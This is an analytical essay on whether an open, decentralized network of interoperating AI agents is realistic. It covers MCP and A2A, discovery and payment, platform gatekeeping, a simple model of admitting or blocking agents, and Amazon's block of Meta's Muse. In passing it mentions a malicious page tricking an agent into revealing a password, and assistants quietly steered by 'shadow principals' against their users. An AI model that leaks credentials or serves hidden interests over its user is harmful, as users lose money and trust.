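# How realistic an open, decentralized web of interoperating AI agents is

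## What "open" and "decentralized" mean for a network of agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, messaging or paying, toward a goal someone gave it. An *assistant agent* acts for a consumer or other user, while a *service agent* acts for a business or other provider and responds to requests from assistant agents. Together they could form a network in which programs do much of the shopping, booking and haggling. Anyone might be free to connect an agent to that network, the way anyone can put up a website, or a few companies might decide who takes part. Economists sometimes call the first outcome a "web of agents" and the second a set of "walled gardens".

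In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) trace the idea of an open web of agents from the multi-agent research of the 1990s through the Semantic Web of the 2000s, an attempt to annotate web pages so that machines could interpret them. In their account, the main obstacle was that agents could not reason well enough to make complicated shared standards worth adopting. A language model can read a hotel's terms in plain English, so agents now depend less on everyone agreeing in advance what each word means, but it is still unsettled who would run the network.

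### One trip, three designs

Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* reports a talk by Ramesh Raskar, who leads Project NANDA, an MIT research initiative on how agents identify and find one another. Raskar imagined a 70-year-old woman in rural India whose agent buys her train ticket to a festival, bargains for a hotel near a clinic and arranges meals that suit her health. A simpler example is a traveller who needs a train ticket, a hotel room and a festival pass for the same weekend, each useless without the other two.

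Suppose first that one platform handles everything. The railway, the hotel and the festival have all accepted its terms. The platform vets their service agents, ranks them, carries the messages and charges the traveller's card once. If the hotel cancels, the platform can refund the whole trip. These dealings are *platform-mediated*, meaning they pass through a company that sets the terms of entry, ranking and payment. The traveller never sees a hotel that the platform turns away. The platform is *gatekeeping* when it uses this control over access to admit, refuse, rank or charge outside agents.

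In a *federated* design, independently run servers exchange messages under a shared protocol, and each user belongs to one server, as with email. The traveller's assistant might run on a bank's server, the hotel's agent on a hotel association's server, and the railway's agent on the railway's own. The bank can block the hotel association's server but cannot remove it from the network. A traveller who dislikes the bank's choices can leave, but how useful that is depends on *exit*, the ability to change operators while keeping identity, contacts and records.

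In the fully open design, each business publishes a description of its agent on its own web domain. The assistant finds the three descriptions through whatever search service or list it can use, checks who signed them, negotiates with each agent and pays each one separately. Nobody can shut the hotel out of the whole network, but nobody has vetted it either. If the hotel turns out not to exist, the traveller still has a festival pass and a train ticket that the other two businesses have no reason to refund.

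### Three properties that come apart

An *open protocol* is a set of published rules for communication that anyone may implement without permission. *Interoperability* is the ability of agents or services made by different parties to work together. A network is *decentralized* when many independent operators run it and none of them can exclude a participant from the whole network. People often use "open" for all three, and arguments about agents often rely on shifting from one meaning to another.

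Publishing a protocol does not guarantee that the agents using it can work together. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) compared eight schemes for connecting agents to tools or to one another, and found none that interoperated with the rest. Even implementations of a single protocol do not always follow its specification. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory page from the catalogue APIs.io, lists 421 providers that publish a machine-readable description of an agent in the A2A protocol's format, but only 258 of those descriptions conform to the specification.

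Interoperability also doesn't guarantee independent operators. Fetch.ai's Agentverse platform lets outside developers register agents that can find, message and pay one another. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, classify it as a decentralized network because registration needs no permission and agents are identified by cryptographic keys. But Agentverse itself provides the hosting, the search function and the mailboxes that hold messages for offline agents. Developers who rely on those services can register freely but depend on a single operator, so for them Agentverse is closer to an app store without a review process than to the web.

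Decentralization does depend on interoperability. Sharma and colleagues argue that without shared standards, coordination drifts toward a few platforms that dictate how people build and deploy agents. But interoperability isn't enough to keep a network decentralized, as email shows. Its protocols are as open as ever, yet far fewer people and organizations run their own mail servers than before. This process, in which a network built on an open protocol comes under the control of a few operators, is called *recentralization*.

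### Six functions, and who could run each

A network can be open in one respect and closed in another, so it helps to look at its parts separately. Booking the trip involves six jobs, and a different party could do each one.

| Function | Its part in the trip | One company runs it | Several operators share it | Participants do it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Showing that an agent really acts for the hotel | Platform account | Domain registrars, banks or certificate issuers | Each owner holds a cryptographic key |
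| Discovery | Finding hotels with a free room | The platform's own ranking | Competing directories or search engines | Agents pass addresses to one another |
| Messaging | Carrying offers and replies | The platform's servers | Federated servers | Agents connect directly |
| Payment | Moving the money, handling refunds | The platform's checkout | Card networks and banks | Direct transfer, or escrow by software |
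| Hosting | Running the agents | The platform's cloud | Competing cloud companies | The owner's own machine |
| Enforcement | Acting against a fraudulent hotel | Suspension of the account | Courts, hosts, payment networks, arbitrators | Each agent refuses partners it has no reason to trust |

The options in the right-hand column are less exotic than they look, though most have drawbacks. *Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works through several of them while designing a network with no single platform that everyone has to trust. For discovery, it proposes a registry of descriptions signed by the agents' owners. This improves on a platform's private list because the registry's operator cannot forge a hotel's description, but the operator can still omit the hotel, which is most of the power a gatekeeper needs. Agents could instead pass addresses among themselves, which removes the operator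 but scales worse and reveals more about who is taking part.

Messaging has a similar problem. If the hotel's agent is offline when the traveller's offer arrives, someone has to store the offer and pay for the storage. That could be the sender, the recipient, or an intermediary that charges a flat fee, though such an intermediary soon starts to resemble an operator. For payment, Xu and colleagues build on a long-standing web status code that means "payment required". The service agent answers a request with a signed price quote, the assistant agent pays by any method the quote allows, and a receipt tied to that exact request releases the service. This mechanism can establish whether payment happened, but not whether the room was clean. Xu and colleagues accept that escrow would still need deadlines, rules of evidence and an arbitrator.

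### What the two main protocols do

Two open protocols dominate current work, and both deal mainly with messaging.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a standard way for an AI application to ask a remote system which operations it offers, invoke one, and receive a structured answer. In the trip example, the assistant agent might use MCP to query the railway's timetable. The remote system is usually a database or a piece of business software rather than another agent. The version of July 28, 2026 made each request self-contained. Under the earlier rules, a server could open a session at the start and expect the session's identifier on every later request. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* (Agentic AI Foundation) explains that this made it awkward to spread traffic over many machines.

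Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, covers the case where both sides are agents. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, sets out the sequence, which applied to the hotel goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant agent fetches the hotel's *agent card*, a structured file at a fixed location on the hotel's domain. The card lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
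2. The assistant authenticates by one of the listed methods and sends a message: two nights, a quiet room, under a certain price.
3. The hotel's agent either replies at once or opens a *task* with its own identifier and status.
4. If it needs the guest's name, the task moves to "input required" and waits.
5. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and a completed one returns its result, here a booking confirmation.

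The assistant sees only what the hotel's agent returns. That agent's reasoning and memory and the hotel's internal tools stay hidden, so two businesses that don't trust each other can use the protocol. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as "vertical", connecting an agent to its tools, and A2A as "horizontal", connecting it to other agents.

The companies that invented these protocols no longer own them. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that houses open-source projects, in June 2025. The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation that December, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. A2A's developers froze version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and the project moved into the new foundation on August 17 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*). By October 2026 the foundation maintained ten projects, up from three at its launch (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic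 AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*), and it has reported 305 member organizations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). This arrangement makes it hard for one company to rewrite the rules in its own favor. It doesn't affect who runs the directories, clouds or checkouts, because the foundation governs the specifications and operates no network.

Much of the table therefore lies outside both protocols. The A2A specification fixes where a card sits on a domain, but an assistant that doesn't already have the hotel's domain has no standard way to find it. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that the address has to come from somewhere else, such as a curated registry or manual configuration. They also stress that a valid signature on a card shows only who published it and that nobody altered it afterwards, so a dishonest hotel can sign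 a false description. Carrying an identity from one platform to another is also difficult. Dey and Viradecha treat it as an open problem whether an agent created on Agentverse could prove its reputation on Amazon's cloud. The Linux Foundation has since taken in a separate project, the Agent Name Service, for verifiable identity and discovery. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe are developing their own payment protocols.

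### How much agents of different organizations deal with each other

The large numbers cited in this field mostly don't measure openness or decentralization. Dey and Viradecha cite more than 110 million monthly downloads for MCP. That figure shows that developers use the software heavily, but it includes automated systems downloading the same package repeatedly, and it doesn't distinguish a company connecting its own agent to its own database from strangers connecting to each other. Similarly, the figure of more than 36,000 agents on Agentverse counts registrations. When Dey and Viradecha tested the platform's roughly 204 documented functions in early 2026, they found 29 fully working with an ordinary access key and another 15 that needed special credentials or parameters.

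A2A's backers cite more than 150 supporting organizations, native support from Google, Amazon and Microsoft's clouds, and production use in supply chains and finance. There is no reason to doubt this, but production use can happen entirely within one company. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how the data company Eon split its internal assistant into several agents and placed three of them behind A2A. The engineers would choose A2A again, but they found that it did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough of a record of where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Engineers can patch these gaps inside one company, but the gaps would be a bigger problem for a hotel dealing with an unknown assistant agent.

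In the most direct measurement, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains for an agent card at the standard location and found 310 valid ones, or about one for every 116,000 domains. *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026) gives a later count of 934 conformant cards. The methods differ, so the two counts cannot be used to calculate a growth rate, but both are tiny relative to the size of the web. A card is also weaker evidence than a working service agent. Lane notes that the card on X's domain comes from the platform that hosts X's documentation.

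These counts come from scans of public domains, so they would miss companies that exchange cards through a private registry or configure each other's addresses by hand, which is how cautious businesses would probably begin. Advertising offers a partial check, because buying ad space normally involves at least two companies. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising firm Adform, estimates that connecting to ad sellers' systems one by one takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 using a shared standard. Despite this incentive, neither of the industry's two competing agent protocols ran at scale in September 2026, according to Schlosser in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026). Xu and colleagues likewise call cross-platform collaboration "the exception". None of these sources counts completed transactions between independent agents,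 so the exact volume is unknown, but all the available evidence suggests it is small.

### The "Web of Agents" proposal

Sharma and colleagues offer the clearest plan for the open design. Under their proposal, the Web of Agents, everyone would adopt four minimal components, all made from parts the web already has. They reject two other remedies for fragmentation. A single mandatory protocol, they argue, tends to stifle experiments and often fails to win adoption. Translators between protocols break whenever either side changes and give attackers another way in. The number of translators also grows quickly, since connecting every pair among *n* protocols takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, which would mean 28 for the eight schemes in the paper's comparison.

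- *Messaging* uses ordinary web requests, the same kind a browser sends.
- *Interaction documents* explain what an agent needs and returns. They follow no fixed format, on the theory that a language model can read whatever it finds.
- *State management* keeps track of a conversation with session identifiers, as websites do with cookies, and stores longer memories in ordinary databases.
- *Discovery* gives each agent a web address and a short description at a predictable location, which search engines for agents would crawl and index.

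Parts of this have already happened. A2A cards sit at a predictable location, and version 1.0 permits plain web requests alongside two more specialized formats, one of which Sharma and colleagues had criticized as unnecessary. Their warning about competing protocols is also somewhat less relevant now that MCP and A2A are in the same foundation. The free-form interaction document remains distinctive. It spares developers a rigid format, but it also feeds a stranger's prose directly into the model that makes the decisions.

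The discovery component could undermine decentralization, a risk that gets too little attention. Crawling the whole web is expensive, and very few companies do it for human users. Even with flawless open messaging, the traveller's assistant could still depend on two or three search engines to find hotels. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that trust, security, privacy and safety remain unsolved, and they don't claim that the four components would keep the number of operators high.

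### Four meanings of "realistic"

Whether such a network is realistic depends on which of four standards one has in mind.

An open, decentralized network of agents is *technically possible* if strangers' agents can complete a job without excessive delay or expense. Xu and colleagues built a prototype in which one agent commissions an image from another and pays for it through escrow. Generating the image took far longer than settling the payment. The prototype shows that such a network is technically possible for at least that kind of task.

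A network of agents is *adopted* if many people and businesses use it to deal with independent organizations when they could have used a platform instead. Downloads, memberships and agent cards are at best early signs of adoption.

A network of agents is *lasting* if it stays decentralized as it grows. Email was widely adopted decades ago, but it has been much less successful at staying decentralized.

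An open network is *dominant* if most dealings between agents go through it. It might be well worth having even if it served only a tenth of travellers, and gave the rest an alternative when a platform raised its fees.

The standards apply to each function separately, so messaging might meet all four while discovery meets only the first. They also help in interpreting forecasts. Raskar told the MIT audience that "nine out of 10 paths" lead to agents under corporate control. That is a forecast about which kind of agent web will dominate, not about whether an open one is realistic, and Raskar still works on the open version.

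## The argument that agents will break down closed platforms

Platforms keep users partly by refusing to connect with rivals. Someone's order history, contacts and reviews sit inside one company's system, and leaving means giving them up. Several researchers expect AI agents to make that refusal ineffective. Their argument has four steps:

1. Agents can translate between data formats and can use interfaces built for people.
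2. Connecting two services therefore becomes cheap, even when one of them doesn't cooperate.
3. Platforms therefore can't hold users by refusing to connect.
4. Markets therefore open up: users switch more easily, newcomers can compete, and platforms lose power.

Each step is less certain than the one before it.

### The universal adapter

Marro and Torr (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*. They describe an end state called *universal interoperability*, in which any two digital services can exchange data, use each other's functions and coordinate work through adapters that an AI model supplies. This holds whether a service publishes a machine-readable interface or only a website for people.

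Suppose the railway's system records a departure date and a return date, while the hotel's system asks for an arrival date and a number of nights. Today a programmer would write the conversion and repair it after every update, and many such connections are never built because they aren't worth the trouble. In Marro and Torr's design, the agent reads the documentation on both sides, infers how the fields correspond and writes a short program to convert between them, which it can reuse for the next traveller. If the hotel has only a booking page, the agent reads the page, fills in the form and clicks, changing its plan when something unexpected appears. Older automation scripts could also fill in forms, but they tended to break when a button moved.

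Sharma and colleagues object that translators between protocols multiply and break. Marro and Torr's adapters would too, but a model could write each one when someone needs it and rewrite it when it fails, which partly answers the objection.

The evidence for the first step is strong. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working replicas of a shop, a forum and similar sites, the best agents completed 8.87% of tasks in March 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main obstacles to agents acting across the web are no longer technical. However, the replica sites don't try to keep agents out, so the scores measure how well agents use sites that are open to them, not whether they can get into sites that try to block them.

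The second step mostly holds, but "cheap" leaves out some risks and burdens. Marro and Torr concede that an agent can invent a match between data fields or omit a real one, which corrupts data without producing an error message. A malicious page can also trick an agent into disclosing a password. They propose a signed document listing what the agent may do, software that checks every action against it, and a way to halt or reverse the agent's work. They consider the checker the hard part because it has to be fast and can't keep interrupting the user with false alarms. Agents also burden websites. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user, though platforms have an interest in giving a high number.

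An agent using a page built for people also gets only what the page offers. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, give the example of caterers, who often publish only a contact form and handle unusual requests in person. An assistant can't negotiate a menu through a contact form, so the caterer has to provide a service agent, which nobody else can build without the caterer's consent.

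### Access without permission

Marro and Torr argue that a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything a person can do on a computer, so a platform gains little by closing its interface. But platforms may still prohibit what an agent is technically able to do. They look for signs of automation, developers hide those signs, and neither side has gained a lasting advantage.

But a platform can deter people from using agents without catching every one. An agent that works inside a user's account puts that account at risk, and someone with ten years of contacts and reputation there may not want to risk losing them for convenience. Platforms can also sue the developer, who is much easier to find than the users. Some platforms already refuse particular agents. Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that Amazon banned Meta's assistant Muse while Shopify welcomed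 it.

Marro and Torr address the worry that agents will overload platforms and avoid their fees by agreeing that interoperability tools should follow the same billing rules, rate limits and contracts as human developers. This concession damages their case more than they acknowledge. If agents follow contracts, a platform can write one that forbids them and keep its users locked in as before. Universal interoperability then requires either agents that break the rules or a legal right of access.

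A platform's power to exclude agents can discourage investment even if the platform never uses it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, an agent provider and a platform that each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform builds security systems. If the platform can exclude agents at will, it can demand a large share of the gains once the other two have invested. They foresee this and invest too little, a problem economists call *hold-up*. So developers will build adapters mainly for platforms that they expect to allow their agents.

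Giving users an unconditional right to delegate would remove that threat, but Zhang and Xu find that agent providers would then spend too little on preventing harm, because some of the harm from an unsafe agent falls on the platform and on other people. They favor *certified delegation*, in which a platform must admit agents that meet verifiable standards, such as proof of the user's authorization and limits on traffic, and may refuse the rest. They also find that platform control does better where other people's privacy or the security of the system matters most. Their results come from theory and illustrative simulations, not data from actual disputes.

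### What platforms sell besides a connection

Even with full access, agents would replace only part of what platforms do. Rothschild and colleagues at Microsoft Research start with what agents can replace. A two-sided platform such as Amazon or OpenTable connects buyers and sellers partly by making them all communicate in the same way. Sellers fill in required fields, buyers use one search page, and both accept the platform's rankings and fees. The effort of communicating also protects existing suppliers, since a customer who changes tax preparers, for example, has to explain their finances again. If an assistant can do the explaining and a service agent can understand it, the standard forms matter less and switching gets easier. In principle, the two agents could then deal with each other directly.

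Rothschild and colleagues don't predict that agents will break down closed platforms. They distinguish *unscripted* interaction, in which agents can discuss anything, from *unrestricted* interaction, in which they can deal with anyone. Better models make interaction unscripted, but whether it is also unrestricted depends on market structure and governance. In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of its own platforms could reach.

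They also expect that some of the work intermediaries do will still be needed. For the festival trip, someone would still have to handle discovery, check that the hotel is as advertised (*validation*), get money back and settle disputes (*remedies*), and cover the traveller if one part of the trip falls through (*insurance*).

Better conversation doesn't supply any of these, since a fraudulent hotel's agent can also be charming and fluent. Validation requires a record of many past dealings, and insurance requires a pool of customers and money in reserve. These requirements favor large operators.

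But these services needn't be part of a marketplace. Rothschild and colleagues think that low switching costs could force intermediaries to compete fiercely and accept smaller profits. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) suggest that discovery might shrink to simple databases of offers that agents query. That seems plausible for train seats, which are nearly all alike, but less so for hotels, where someone has to judge quality. Rothschild and colleagues expect honest human feedback to become the scarce resource. They also expect paid ranking to persist, even on an open network, if a few discovery services dominate it.

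### The assistant maker as the new gatekeeper

If platforms do lose their power and a traveller can reach every hotel through one assistant, the company behind that assistant will decide which hotels the traveller sees. Marro and Torr list this among the risks of their proposal.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, sort intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between two, whose interests they serve, and how far they determine what the parties can do. A lawyer represents a client. A shopping platform goes between buyers and sellers, sets the rules for both and takes a cut. A *platform agent* is an assistant that works like the shopping platform and serves the company that controls it. An *agent advocate* acts only for its user, ideally on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what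 it does.

Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to be platform agents by default, because existing platforms have the users and data and need to recover billions of dollars of AI investment, while the newer AI companies want to become platforms themselves. Events have roughly matched this so far. Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. Colville warns that a dominant agent could charge merchants excessive commissions and favor advertisers.

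With six rich competitors rather than a monopoly, much depends on how easily users can switch. Kapoor and colleagues worry that an assistant with years of knowledge about its user will serve them much better than a new one could. The adapter argument offers some hope, since a new assistant could ask the old one to write out everything it knows. But the old assistant's maker would have to allow this, and a list of preferences may omit much of what made the assistant useful.

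Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, describe a source of concentration that would remain even if data transfer were perfect. An assistant that represents 25% of buyers can bargain with the retailer Target by threatening to send them elsewhere, which a single shopper can't do. This leverage adds up across products. An assistant might act for 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers. None of these shares would normally count as dominance under competition law, but a shop that sells all three products faces the combined threat. The better terms an assistant wins attract more users, which helps it negotiate still better terms.

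This feedback loop has two weak points. First, an assistant can't credibly threaten to withhold shoppers who consult several assistants. Second, carrying out the threat would mean steering some users away from Target when Target had the best offer for them. A true agent advocate couldn't do that, so strict loyalty to each user limits users' collective bargaining power.

Users would find it hard to spot a disloyal assistant. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others whose aims shape an assistant without its user knowing. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) explains how small biases could add up over a task with many steps. The assistant might choose a partner's booking site, then that site's insurance, then its maker's payment service. Each choice would look reasonable, but together they would favor the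 maker.

### Can advocates compete?

To make advocates viable, Kapoor and colleagues propose publicly funded computing power and open models, so that no company can withdraw the model an advocate runs on. They also want credentials for agents, open protocols, and rules that stop platforms from blocking authorized agents. Independent clearinghouses would secure transactions and provide recourse after misconduct. Kapoor and colleagues argue that clearinghouses wouldn't become the new platforms, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would perform only one. This is unconvincing, because card networks don't run marketplaces either, and merchants still have trouble refusing their terms.

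Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections to the whole program, including that users may prefer the convenience of platform agents. They reply that there is a spectrum between platform agents and advocates, and that society should move as far toward advocates as is feasible and safe. A harder objection is that companies selling advocates will face the same temptations as other companies, and that earlier efforts to decentralize technology often failed. They answer that agents can escape network effects, and that a user-centric company can build an advocate without anyone's cooperation. But this answer assumes the third step of the argument, because such an agent is of little use if platforms can keep it out.

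Kolt and Lazar have since put more emphasis on permission, arguing with Pattison and colleagues that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authorized agent. Under their proposal, agents would identify themselves, platforms would disclose how they treat agents, and any restriction would have to address a concrete risk by the least restrictive means. They compare agents to screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a user and a website. They accept that platforms currently have wide discretion to refuse agents, so they are arguing for a change in the law.

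Another approach would leave the big companies in place but require them to be loyal to their users. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, for companies that design and deploy conversational assistants. However, an agent bound to serve its user's best interests may override the user's wishes, for instance by refusing to recommend a vape.

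### Open access and competitive prices

Wider choice doesn't guarantee lower prices either. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues recall in *The Coasean Singularity?* that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers because shoppers could compare so easily, but the differences persisted. When products differ, better search can help each buyer find a close match, and the seller can charge more for it. Sellers can also make their prices harder to compare.

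Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, reach a similar result in a model with three products of high, middle and low quality. A platform hosts two of them, and an AI assistant can recommend the third from outside. The assistant lowers both hosted products' prices when they are the high- and low-quality ones, but both prices can rise when they are the high- and middle-quality ones. The seller of the middle-quality product may give up on customers who would pay little, because winning them would mean cutting the price for everyone else. This result is theoretical, but it shows that the fourth step can fail even when the assistant is accurate and can recommend products from outside the platform.

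### Which steps stand

Agents can already translate formats and use ordinary websites, so the first step of the argument holds. The second step holds for tasks that a website already supports, if one counts the cost of supervision and extra traffic.

The third step depends on incentives and law. Platforms will connect if agents bring them more business than they take away, or if a court or legislature requires them to. Current rules may not suit AI agents well. The think tank ICLE argues that the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms, may soon be outdated because its design predates AI intermediaries.

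The fourth step needs all of this, as well as assistants that users can leave and independent suppliers of validation, remedies and insurance. Without them, agents could weaken today's platforms but still leave most users dependent on a few assistant makers.

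## Why platforms admit, block or charge outside agents

A platform that can keep agents out may still let them in if they bring enough business. In 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse within weeks of its launch, while Walmart built a separate access point for such assistants.

### Gatekeeping, security and scraping

Websites sometimes block AI agents without meaning to. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) attributes blocking to security rules, software that mistakes agents for scrapers, and deliberate exclusion.

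Ordinary security rules target a particular harm, such as password theft, and apply to anyone who might cause it. One way to tell them from gatekeeping is to ask whether an agent could comply by changing its behavior. It could comply with a rule that requires agents to identify themselves, but not with one that reserves shopping for the platform's own assistant. Some blocks are accidental. Meta's Muse ran into Walmart's anti-bot checks even though Walmart was a Meta partner, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article. Walmart said it hadn't designed the checks to stop AI assistants.

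Scrapers are programs that copy a site's content in bulk. *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* (McKay and Spina, 2026) describes an old bargain in which sites let search engines in for free and received links in return. AI companies now crawl sites to train models and generate answers, and links back are optional. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) notes that AI services can also help publishers by referring readers to them. But unlike most scrapers, a shopping agent represents someone who wants to buy.

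Some programs serve both shoppers and people who only want information. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon changed its instructions to crawlers to exclude ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages to answer a user's question. The user may be about to buy a kettle or may only want to know what kettles cost. The instructions aren't legally binding, and a crawler can ignore them.

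### What a human visitor is worth

Someone who opens a delivery app to order a burrito also sees sponsored restaurants, a dessert offer and an invitation to join a membership plan. An agent may just order the burrito. *The DoorDash problem and the great AI browser fight* explains that the service then loses the additional money it can make when people use its app or website themselves. *Decoder*, a technology podcast, calls this "the DoorDash problem".

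When an agent shops for someone, the platform's most obvious loss is advertising, because sellers pay for sponsored positions so that people will notice them. The platform also loses chances to sell extras and learns less about its customers, since a person's browsing shows which products they considered and rejected, while an agent may show only what they bought.

The direct relationship with customers may be worth more to a platform than any of these. Customers who always start at the platform will probably return there, but an assistant could send their next order elsewhere. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, describes the worry that an intermediary will answer the questions and keep the data that the business used to, and take a cut of its margin. Serving agents also adds running costs. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare argues that websites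 bear nearly all the costs of agents but never see the person behind one, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

But a platform that admits agents also gains sales it would otherwise miss. Some buyers would never have found it, and others would go elsewhere if their agent couldn't get in. In *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else*, Ginzburg (2026) writes that agents a platform turns away "just stop sending your customers to you". Ginzburg runs an AI company and has an interest in persuading businesses of this.

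Walmart has found that shoppers who arrive through AI agents are more likely to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026). This is encouraging for platforms that admit agents, but it doesn't show that these shoppers are worth more than those who come directly. Many have browsed elsewhere and decided what to buy before they reach Walmart, which gives it less opportunity to show them advertisements and suggest extras.

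### A simple model

A simple model of the choice uses three quantities. *H* is what a platform earns from a customer who visits directly, *A* is what it earns from one who comes through an agent, and *s* is the share of would-be agent users whose business the platform loses if it blocks agents.

Take 100 customers who would like to use an agent. If the platform admits their agents, it earns 100 × *A*. If it blocks them, it keeps only those who are willing to come in person, and earns 100 × (1 − *s*) × *H*. Admitting therefore pays when

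*A* > (1 − *s*) × *H*, which is the same as *s* > 1 − *A*/*H*.

Suppose *H* is $10 and *A* is $6. These figures, like all the dollar amounts in the model, are illustrative. Admitting the agents earns $600 from 100 customers. If blocking drives away 30 of them, the other 70 bring in $700, so blocking earns more. If it drives away 50, the rest bring in $500. The two options earn the same when 40 customers leave, so admitting the agents earns more when *s* is above 40%.

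The value of *s* varies widely between businesses. A small hotel's *s* is close to 100% because few people would have visited its website without help, so almost any positive *A* justifies admitting agents. The only railway into the festival town has a low *s* because it can block every agent and lose hardly any customers.

At an *s* of 20%, the platform earns $8 per customer by blocking agents and $6 by admitting them, so it will admit them if their makers pay an access fee of more than $2 per customer. An assistant maker will agree only if it earns more than that from each customer. Above the 40% threshold, the platform may pay the assistant maker instead. At an *s* of 60%, blocking earns the platform $4 per customer, so it would pay a commission of up to $2. Whether the assistant maker pays a fee or receives a commission therefore depends on which side needs the other more.

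When a rival admits outside agents, *s* usually rises because customers can take their agents there instead. *A* can also fall if agents compare the two shops and force prices down.

| Situation | *s* | Admitting earns | Blocking earns | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | $6 | $8 | Block |
| Assistant maker pays a $3 fee | 20% | $9 | $8 | Admit |
| A rival admits agents | 50% | $6 | $5 | Admit |
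| A rival admits agents and price comparison cuts *A* to $4 | 50% | $4 | $5 | Block |
| Agents' mistakes cost the platform $10 per customer on average | 90% | −$4 | $1 | Block |

An industry could therefore settle into either pattern. If every large shop blocks agents, customers have few alternatives, *s* stays low and each shop is right to keep blocking. Once a large shop opens up, blocking becomes more expensive for the others.

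The model leaves out a cost that matters most to a market leader. Admission makes agents more useful, which encourages people who now visit directly to start using one. Each customer who switches costs the platform $4, the difference between *H* and *A*. If one direct customer switches for every two who already wanted to use an agent, admission is worth only $4 per original agent user, and the threshold rises from 40% to 60%. A leading platform therefore has a reason to block agents before its customers get used to them.

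### Amazon and Muse

Meta released its Muse agent in the United States in early September 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that people downloaded it more than 730,000 times within five days. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On September 20, Amazon told users that it was blocking the agent.

Amazon gave two main reasons. Muse didn't identify itself as an agent, although Amazon's terms require agents to do so in the text of their web requests. It could also open a user's account pages and purchase history when the user asked, which Amazon regarded as undisclosed third-party access to customer accounts. Amazon said more broadly that such applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

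Meta replied that a company that turns away a personal agent is also turning away the customer who uses it. Meta also cites its safeguards: each user's Muse runs in an isolated virtual machine, and a second agent, Sentinel, reviews purchases and keeps passwords and card numbers from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) finds that Amazon's description partly contradicts Meta's assurances. But Muse could still read everything behind the login even if Sentinel hides the password from it. Deutscher also notes that when Amazon acted, Meta could in theory see the data in users' Muse instances and was testing a version that would prevent this.

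Advertising gives Amazon a commercial motive to block outside agents. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, TechSpot reports. Advertising's share of profit is probably larger, since showing an ad costs much less than buying and delivering a product. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship.

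Amazon probably has a large gap between *H* and *A* and a low *s*, because many of its customers are used to shopping there. The model therefore predicts that Amazon will block agents, and it does. This only weakly confirms the model, since nobody outside Amazon knows its *s* and the security explanation predicts the same decision. A reversal would be more informative. If Amazon admitted Muse after losing customers to Walmart, without any improvement in Muse's security, that would suggest commercial reasons had mattered more than security.

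### The blocks of October 2026

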